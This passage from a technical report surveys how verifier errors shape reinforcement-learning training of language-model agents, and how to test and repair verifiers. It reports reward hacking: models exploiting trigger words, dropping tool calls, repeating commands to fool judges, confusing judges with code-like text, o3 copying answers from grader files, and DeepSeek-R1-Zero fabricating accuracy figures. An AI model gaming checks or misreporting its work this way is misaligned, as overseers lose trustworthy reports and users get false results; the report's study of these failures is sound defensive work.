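At two fixed points late in training, the average score was within 1 point of noise-free training with up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points with 30%. The confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Even with 50% noise, the model improved on its starting score of 48.7%, probably because the noise never inverted the penalty for leaving out the code block. In a smaller check on graduate-level science questions, one run without noise reached 60.0% accuracy and one with 30% noise reached 60.3%.

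Inverting a whole group is a mild error because it reverses every advantage in the group, so at 20% noise four correct updates outweigh each reversed one. A model judge usually scores each attempt separately, and its errors change the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of attempts individually, the best score fell to 86.4%. When they flipped individual test results, it fell to 85.4%. Each figure comes from two runs.

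Individual errors may do more damage on hard tasks, where a false accept can be the only success in its group. If the agent fails all eight attempts at a request, a verifier with a 10% false-accept rate will pass at least one of them 57% of the time. If the verifier passes just one, that attempt gets the same +2.65 advantage as a lone real success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with correct answers reached by chance. Random errors reward a different bad attempt each time, so these updates partly cancel out over many groups.

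Tolerance to noise also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the agent's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the agent's score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but random errors wouldn't normally produce this pattern.

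### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could measure everything exactly. A program with one deliberate flaw checked the models' answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after 500 training steps.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
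| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

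The experiments had three outcomes. Random errors and systematic false rejects *delayed* training, but in most cases accuracy ended near the result without verifier errors. With the tolerance for near misses and the "Certainly" flaw, accuracy rose and then *plateaued*, because almost every attempt got the full reward and GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from. With the "python" flaw, accuracy *collapsed*. The same patterns appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

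The two keywords had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually accompanies each word. With the "Certainly" flaw, they opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly, whereas the "python" flaw led them to write what looked like a program and make up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to attempts containing it. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, so a perfect verifier gives the right ones +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the pattern appears in one right attempt and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.33. They trained OLMo3 with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger, and four of them illustrate the results:

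| Trigger phrase | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases that correlated with wrong answers caused collapse. With "reason step by", the model eventually repeated the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify", a rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage, disappeared before the model could exploit it. Phrases that correlated with correct answers spread along with the correct reasoning, whether or not they were initially common, and training plateaued.

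A trigger also has to work reliably to cause full collapse. When the verifier accepted every answer containing "python", both models collapsed. When it accepted 80% of such answers, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen3 began to collapse, recovered after about step 100 and ended below the clean result. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, and training was only slightly delayed. Results for "Certainly" and the near misses also improved as the flaw became less reliable.

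One likely explanation is that, at 100%, no correct answer can earn more than the trigger. At 50%, a model that solves more than half the problems earns more by solving them than by using the trigger. But the models began at about 20% accuracy, so this doesn't explain why they ignored the trigger early on.

Some systematic verifier errors don't teach a model anything it can reuse on other problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems twice, once with the original unit tests, which always accept certain wrong programs, and once with a much larger set of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the false accepts Zhang audited were actually wrong code. But the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points on new problems, and false accepts didn't become more common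 during the 400 training steps. This may be because each wrong program passes only on its own problem. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

### Why the average error rate didn't predict the outcome

A developer would normally measure a verifier's error rate on the agent's outputs before training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, this rate could make a verifier seem either better or worse for training than it was.

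In one test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so its false-reject rate began near 100%. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and went on to improve. OLMo3 inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Another test changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse than before, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

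The false-accept rate also changes as the agent learns. For the verifier that accepts near misses, it reached nearly 100% by about step 50, because almost all of the model's remaining wrong answers were close enough to pass. The true-accept rate was 100% throughout, so $J$ fell to almost 0, and the theory predicts the plateau seen at that point.

Even tracking $J$ throughout training wouldn't have predicted the "python" collapse, because that verifier accepted every right answer and $J$ could therefore never be negative. The theory assumes that all bad attempts have the same chance of acceptance, but this verifier always accepted one kind and rejected the rest. Fake programs therefore earned the same reward as correct sums.

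### Whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false accepts did 1.4 points more harm than false rejects at the same $J$. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy fell faster as they added false rejects than as they added false accepts, and sampling more attempts per problem didn't close the gap with training without added errors. They take this as evidence that computation can't make up for a poor verifier, but the remedy in the theory is longer training, which is different from more attempts per problem.

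False rejects also matter with real verifiers. *TinyV* examines a large mathematics dataset in which, by the count in *Checking the Checkers*, 38.5% of the responses the checker rejected were correct. Correcting these verdicts raised the trained model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, but their results can't settle the dispute because they applied each error to a whole group. With that design, swapping the two rates produces exactly the same distribution of advantages.

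In theory, the results may be compatible because $\sigma$ depends on the agent's success rate. The table gives the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, for the two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3.

| Agent's success rate | 70% false rejects, no false accepts | 70% false accepts, no false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 1.26 |

False accepts weaken the signal more than false rejects do when fewer than half of the attempts are good, and less when more than half are. Rad and colleagues' model started with a success rate of 12.8%, where the formula predicts that false accepts are worse. If Mitsuhashi and colleagues' models solved most of their problems for much of the training, the formula also predicts their result, that false rejects are worse.

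The difference is smaller with real groups of eight attempts. At a 20% success rate, the verifier with false rejects gives all eight attempts a 0 in 61% of groups, while the other verifier gives all eight the same reward in 11% of groups. When these unanimous groups are taken into account, the gap is 0.73 for the verifier with false rejects and 0.61 for the other.

Egashira and colleagues' results with random errors fit this explanation only partly. Random false rejects lowered OLMo3's performance more than random false accepts did (13.5 points against 6.1), but false accepts did more harm to Qwen3 (3.4 points against 1.5). A direct test would compare both kinds of error at the same $J$ on easy and hard tasks, using the same model.

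The evidence is clearer for errors that the agent can learn to trigger. False accepts caused every plateau and collapse in the table of flaws above, while models usually learned to work around false rejects. They can't do this if the verifier rejects everything of a certain kind. If a judge failed every itinerary with a ferry, for example, the agent would learn nothing from it about planning ferry trips.

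### What changes when every turn must pass

*Checking the Checkers* covers work up to September 2026 and found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents over long runs. Among the 46 training studies it covers, 44 use a Qwen model, and most tasks are mathematical. Conclusions about agents are therefore mostly inference.

The arithmetic for random errors still applies, but $J$ now depends on the number of turns. The table uses the invented agent from the previous section, with 40% good plans, 30% infeasible ones and 30% with one inconsistent detail. It assumes the same judges and the same success rate on every request.

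| Verifier | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | $J$ | Unanimous groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory check alone | 95% | 53% | 0.43 | 5% |
| Both checks, 7 turns | 77% | 12% | 0.65 | 2% |
| Both checks, 20 turns | 52% | 8% | 0.44 | 10% |
| Both checks, 64 turns | 14% | 2% | 0.11 | 58% |

Adding turn checks raises $J$ for a seven-turn run, even though it lowers recall. Beyond about 20 turns, false rejects accumulate enough that the trajectory check alone has the higher $J$. By 64 turns, more than half the groups are unanimous and contribute nothing to the agent's learning.

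But these values of $J$ hold only while the agent keeps making the same mix of mistakes. An agent trained on the trajectory check alone would learn to avoid infeasible plans but have little reason to stop inventing details. If all its bad plans had an invented detail, the false-accept rate would be 95% and $J$ would be 0. With both checks and seven turns, $J$ would still be 0.61. So turn checks may be worth having even in runs of more than 20 turns, where the average error rates favour leaving them out.

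Systematic false rejects would also change the agent's behaviour. If the judge failed searches whose results the travel agent discarded, the agent could learn to search less, much as Qwen3 switched to Chinese, except that the itineraries might get worse.

Scoring each turn separately avoids the accumulation, because each turn check in the example keeps a $J$ of 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77 however long the run is. Yet *CM2* reports that its agents collapsed when each step or exchange had its own advantage, and attributes this to noisy verdicts. If those errors were random and $J$ was positive, the theory would predict slower learning rather than collapse. Either some of the errors were systematic, or a step can pass its own check and still make the rest of the run worse.

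Judges without a reference answer, such as those for travel plans, may also become less reliable as the agent improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites one such verifier that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones. For the stronger models, its $J$ is positive only if it accepts more than 83% of right answers.

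## How agents exploit verifier errors

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward through a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. It requires no intent and no information about the verifier, because GRPO reinforces whatever scored above the group's average, including behavior that triggers false accepts. Tool use creates more ways to do this, because a verifier may not check which calls the agent left out, whether a step accomplished anything, or where an answer came from.

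### Making fewer tool calls

A turn-level verifier scores only the turns an agent takes, so the agent can avoid low scores by making fewer tool calls. Ma and colleagues saw this when they trained agents with TRM, their model for scoring tool calls. Calls late in a run tend to score lower because one mistake leads to others. If GRPO normalises all the call scores in a group together, late calls fall below the average, and training makes the agent less likely to make them.

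Suppose one attempt stops after two searches, which score 0.8 and 0.6. Another makes two equally good searches and then a third that scores 0.4. The five scores have a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of about 0.15, which gives these normalised scores:

| Attempt | First search | Second search | Third search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after two searches | +1.07 | −0.27 | – | +0.80 |
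| Makes a third search | +1.07 | −0.27 | −1.60 | −0.80 |

The third search lowers the attempt's total by 1.60, even if it finds something the agent needs. Normalising the rewards for each turn separately removes this penalty, because GRPO then compares each third search only with other third searches.

Across seven question-answering datasets, agents trained with pooled scores made 2.36 calls per question, compared with 2.72 for separate scores. The difference was larger on general questions (1.97 against 2.50) than on questions that require combining several facts (2.65 against 2.89). Some of the calls that pooling eliminated were therefore probably unnecessary, which may be why it lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

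Giving the call scores too much weight can lower accuracy. In PPO, each call adds a score between 0 and 1, so an agent can collect more reward by making more calls. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 34.9% to 30.6%, below the 32.8% for training without TRM.

A rule that every turn must pass, like the one in the travel agent's reward, also favours short runs, because each extra turn is another chance to fail. Take the invented turn check from earlier, which passes 97% of consistent turns and 20% of inconsistent ones, and suppose the agent misreports 5% of tool responses. An extra turn then passes with probability

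$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.93$$

The extra call is worthwhile only if it makes the run at least 1/0.93 ≈ 1.07 times as likely to pass all the other checks. If 60% of runs pass those checks without the call, more than 64% must pass with it.

In the Wuhan run, for example, a route search would help the traveller. But if the feasibility judge accepts the agent's guess that crossing the city takes an hour, the search would lower the agent's expected reward.

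Short runs, which Ning and colleagues treat as a warning sign, can also be an improvement, because their untrained model overused its tools. Their agent made 12,883 tool calls in one pass through 500 training requests with eight attempts each, or about three calls per attempt. A judge that passes 97% of consistent turns would pass 91% of consistent three-turn runs, so this agent probably faces only modest pressure to avoid calls. The pressure would be stronger for agents with longer runs.

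### Repeating steps to appear persistent

An agent can also make many tool calls that only resemble good work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software bugs and carry out command-line tasks. The agent first writes a plan with several stages, such as finding the relevant files and testing a repair. Each stage earns +1 if it meets its conditions and −1 if it doesn't. Code checks the conditions it can decide directly, and a model judge assesses the rest.

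One condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the program. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without changing the program.

Wang and colleagues therefore added code that detects repeated commands, commands that do nothing, and similar patterns. These checks can lower a step's reward but never raise it, so the agent can't collect points by learning to satisfy them. A flagged step gets a reward of −1, or less if its reward was already lower:

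| Run | Stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | Passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful run always scores higher than any step in a failed run, so the stage verdicts can't outweigh the outcome. As a further precaution, Wang and colleagues use the stage rewards and penalties only in groups where no attempts succeed or at least 75% do, and use the outcome alone in the rest.

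The penalty is large in successful runs but small in failed ones. If every attempt fails, a repeated test that fools the judge gets −1 and the other steps in its stage get −0.8, while an honest step in a stage that fell short gets −1.2. GRPO could therefore still favour the deceptive attempt.

The penalties nevertheless had a clear effect in a 30-step training experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 44.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. It solved 49.4% after training without the penalties and 56.0% after training with them. The agent trained without penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties. The empty commands also filled its context, leaving less room for useful information.

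With the penalties, the flagged behaviour almost disappeared. Other kinds of reward hacking may remain, because the code counts only the patterns on its list. The penalties may also apply to some legitimate repetition, such as rerunning a test that sometimes fails at random.

### Confusing the judge with unusual text

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the ARE verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fool it in search tasks. The verdict in these tasks depends almost entirely on a model judge that compares the agent's one message with the reference answer.

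The agent began to include code-like text in its messages, and this text became more complex as training continued. In one task, the user asked which contact they had the most events with. The agent's message announced a result but had template code where the name should have been. Froger and colleagues report that such text overwhelmed the judge and produced false accepts.

They fixed this by having the judge also assess the message's style, using the same check for every task. In follow-up experiments, the agent no longer exploited the verifier. The style check probably helps because the judge can detect that a message is unsuitable for a user without working out what the code means. A verifier for programming tasks would need a different fix, since the right answer there is often code.

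The ARE verifier's precision of 0.99 was measured on a labelled test sample, and an agent that trains against the verifier can move towards behaviour that the sample doesn't include. Search tasks seem especially vulnerable because the reward depends so heavily on one judgment. In a task with several write actions, the agent also has to get the tools, recipients and order right, which code can check.

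### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

A model can also learn to write answers that a judge scores too highly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising reward reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions without tools. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met.

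Some training runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three more capable models scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

The table compares each judge with the panel. The first three columns of figures describe answers from the untrained model as shares of all criteria, so the errors are not the false-accept and false-reject rates used elsewhere in this report. The last column gives the *exploitation rate* during training, which Mahmoud and colleagues calculated every 25 iterations as the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

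| Judge and subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly denies credit | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

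With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The reward and the panel's score stayed close together with the stronger judge. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller model when trained on medical questions with the weak judge.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the model hasn't learned to exploit the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria at every checkpoint by accident. If the model also makes 60 real improvements early in training but only 20 later, the rate rises from 40% (40 of 100) to 67% (40 of 60).

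HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides stronger evidence. There, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake:

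- In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. A travel judge would make this mistake if it credited "arrives before 3 p.m. and stays near the river" when only the train was suitable.
- In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer had left it out.
- In 29%, the answer covered a related point or the general topic, but not the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was similar. Training made the mistakes more frequent but did not change these proportions much.

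Because a panel of large models is expensive to run, the same team proposes a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the trained model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Across the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop.

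A more accurate judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After the model went through medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's for 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

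One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only about 9% concerned factual accuracy or things to avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline. HealthBench may miss part of the decline, since about 76% of its own weight also rewards inclusion.

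The travel agent's feasibility rubric could have a similar weakness. Its six questions include whether an itinerary is complete and whether it has a backup plan, but none is about irrelevant advice. An agent might therefore get better verdicts by adding options that the traveller doesn't need.

### Shortcuts in tool-using models

Models may also take shortcuts on tasks they haven't trained on. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models used files and a command line for tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution but also offered chances to cheat.

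A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the results on hidden data. Separate rules check the record of commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a service log. It found a file belonging to the grader and copied the answers, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. Because the answers were correct, the copying was visible only in the record of commands and file accesses.

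When DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model, it made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, but the grader detected the invented figures by recomputing them.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, or 180 tasks if we count each task in a chain. Out of 180 tasks, those rates would mean 25 exploits by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and one by DeepSeek-V3.

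The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and Thaman presents it as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with reward hacking. But the two models differ in all their later training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-V3 had supervised fine-tuning, which may have discouraged shortcuts. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of skipping supervised fine-tuning.

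In 72% of the exploit episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero described its invented figures as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. This reasoning can help a judge find an exploit, but a persuasive justification might also lead the judge to accept the exploit.

Making the environment harder to exploit lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still solved as many tasks as before. One of the changes removed the agent's access to the grader's files, and o3 then solved the log task legitimately.

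The true exploit rates may be higher. Thaman manually reviewed 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. With a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is close to the average exploit rate before the changes. Models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks took more shortcuts on harder versions, so a low rate on standard tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

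### What each level of check blocks and encourages

The table lists the effects we would expect from checking the finished result and from checking individual turns.

| Behaviour | Check on the result | Check on each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a useful call | Catches it only if the result is visibly worse | Can encourage it, if scores are pooled or every turn must pass |
| Repeating a step without doing any work | Gives no reward for it | Can encourage it, if a judge rewards persistence |
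| Adding unnecessary detail to the answer | Can encourage it, if the rubric mainly lists things to include | Catches details that contradict a tool response |
| Copying the answer from the grader's files | Accepts a correct copy | Catches it if the check covers file access |
| Inventing an intermediate result | Catches it if a program recomputes the result | Catches it if the check compares the result with tool responses |
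| Writing text that confuses a model judge | May accept it | May accept it |

Adding turn checks can therefore create incentives that rewarding only the result doesn't. An agent rewarded only for fixing a bug gains nothing by rerunning the same test, but it can earn more reward that way if a judge also gives points for persistence. Penalty-only checks avoid this incentive, but they can still discourage useful calls, because the agent can avoid penalties by making fewer calls.

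Requiring the agent to pass both trajectory-level and turn-level checks protects less against confusing text than the number of checks suggests, because the agent only has to get the verifier to wrongly pass the checks it would otherwise fail. If an itinerary's only fault is an invented departure time, the agent may fail just one turn-level check. An itinerary with several faults would fail more checks, but DeepSeek-R1 performs both levels of check for the travel agent, so text that confuses it in one check could well confuse it in the others. A program that looks up the departure time in the stored train list would avoid this problem, although the agent might still find a flaw in how the program extracts the time from the itinerary.

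## Testing and repairing verifiers

Developers can look for a verifier's flaws before training by giving it work that they already know to be good or bad.

### Planting known errors

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tests verifiers by *fuzzing*, or automatically generating many awkward inputs to see which ones cause mistakes. One test used 500 faulty tool calls for tasks such as scheduling an event or sending an email. Some named the wrong tool, and others had wrong values, duplicate fields or extra text around the call. Ray started with a checker that looked only for the required fields, then made it stricter one step at a time.

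| Check added | Wrong calls accepted (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct argument values | 187 |
| No unexpected fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| No text outside the call | 0 |

Checking argument values removed the most false accepts. A schema check like the one Kulkarni and colleagues use covers names and data types but not values, so it would accept a hotel search for the wrong night.

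All 500 calls were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would also have reached 0. Similarly, when Ray ran the open-source validator `jsonschema` on 80 wrong calls, it accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A test set therefore needs valid cases too. For the ARE verifier's self-tests, Froger and colleagues altered reference runs in ways that kept some valid and made others invalid.

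Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, plants errors in complete runs. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from the coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the benchmark's tests still passed the run. The tests match each new request to a coworker who owes money but don't count the requests.

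Abrich repeated the last write action in 48 tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed the tests. In 33 of those, the app recorded no additional change, so accepting them may have been correct. The other six were confirmed false accepts. A tester therefore has to confirm that each planted error had a bad effect before counting its acceptance as a verifier error. With a count added, the tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted the six correct ones.

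AppWorld's tests also rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich left out some work or changed a value. The tests were good at checking that the agent did what the user asked, but not at catching extra actions. Abrich chose the edits after reading the tests' code, so the counts don't show how common such flaws are. The flaws still matter for training, because three published methods train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task and would give the duplicate request full reward.

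Planted faults can also show what a check on the final state misses. *GameLogicBench* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that control game logic. Checking only the end of each run missed 236 of 666 planted faults (35%) that the full evaluator caught by checking the game as it ran.

### Training against an exact verifier

These tests show what a verifier accepts, but not what an agent would learn from it. Measuring that requires the true reward for every attempt, which researchers rarely have. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute the true reward exactly.

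The task is to explain access decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks a tool call based on ten facts, such as the user's role, the destination, and whether the message contains personal data. A 4-billion-parameter model receives the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining it. The facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which facts determined each decision. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, but would not if any fact were removed from the set.

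The true reward combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited facts that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation cites. The reward is

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight facts, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its reward was about 0.55.

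Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven degraded verifiers:

- *Outcome-only* checks that the explanation states the right decision.
- *Sufficiency* checks how far the cited facts guarantee the decision, but ignores irrelevant ones.
- *Recall-only* drops the precision term.
- *Noise* randomly changes which facts count as cited.
- *Coarse* treats related facts as interchangeable.
- *Outdated* is missing one of the rules.
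- *Model judge* uses a language model to identify the cited facts.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited the verifiers using test explanations for 60 decisions. There were six kinds of explanation: those that cited a complete reason, half of a reason, all ten facts, only irrelevant facts, or no facts, and those that stated the wrong decision. The researchers then calculated each verifier's selection error (how often it preferred the worse of two explanations), counting each tie as half an error.

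This small example uses a decision with one minimal sufficient reason made up of four facts. The sufficiency scores of 0.8 and 0.5 are invented.

| Explanation | True reward | Outcome-only | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the four relevant facts | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cites two of them | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cites all ten facts | 0.57 | 1 | 1.0 |
| States only the decision | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The four explanations form six pairs. The outcome-only verifier ties on all six, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as guessing. The sufficiency check wrongly ranks ten facts above two and ties on ten against four, so its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25. In the real audit, the corresponding errors were 0.504 and 0.208.

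The audit also measured whether each verifier overrated or underrated work by averaging the verifier's score minus the true reward. In the example, the sufficiency check overrates explanations by 0.27 on average.

The model then trained against each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every attempt without affecting the training. Before this training, the model's true reward on unseen rules was 0.731. The selection errors in the table differ slightly from those above because they come from a second audit, based on the training rules. Where a cell has two figures, they are from two training runs.

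| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average overrating | Steps with no signal | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise (15%) | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |
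| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |

One of the four outcomes was *padding*, which occurred with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. With the sufficiency verifier, the model went from citing five or six facts per explanation to about eight, because an irrelevant fact could never lower its score. In the first run, the verifier's final reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations used slightly fewer words than before, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

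With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all eight attempts got the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

Noise weakened the signal. At a 5% noise rate, the final true reward was 0.821, close to the result with the exact verifier. At 15% and 30%, the model ended up worse than it started.

The other three verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. The outdated verifier gave rewards of only 0.62 and 0.46 at the end of training, but the model did about as well as it did with the exact verifier. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so scoring every attempt too low makes no difference if the order is right.

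Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that overrating is more dangerous than underrating. They estimate that it does 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error, after adjusting for the share of steps that had a signal. The estimate depends heavily on that adjustment, because without it the sufficiency check and 15% noise, which had similar selection errors, did almost the same damage. A replication with different training software provides better evidence. In that replication, the sufficiency check lowered true reward by 0.083, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018.

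The sufficiency result replicated in direction but not in size. In ten further runs, which included a second base model, training with the sufficiency check always ended with a lower true reward than training with the exact verifier. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven runs, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of training didn't explain the smaller effect. A developer could therefore use the audit to predict the kind of problem to expect, but not its severity.

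Explaining access decisions is also very different from planning a trip. The model wrote a few sentences, made no tool calls, and had at most 4 billion parameters. On 14 real access policies, the audit gave similar results (0.488 for outcome-only and 0.165 for sufficiency), but the task was too easy for training to test the audit's predictions.

An audit's selection error also depends on which test cases the developer includes. In the example above, removing the explanation that cites all ten facts lowers the sufficiency check's selection error from 0.25 to 0.

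### Predicting which flaw an agent will exploit

An agent can't exploit a flaw if it never produces the work that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the agent produces a faulty pattern by how often the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of attempts per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting agent's attempts that show the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. The exposure is the expected number of times per step that the pattern earns a reward.

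They tested this on maths problems, with a model judge that compared each answer with a reference. Some judges accept answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In one run, with 256 attempts per step, the two patterns started like this:

| Answer | Share of attempts | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 |

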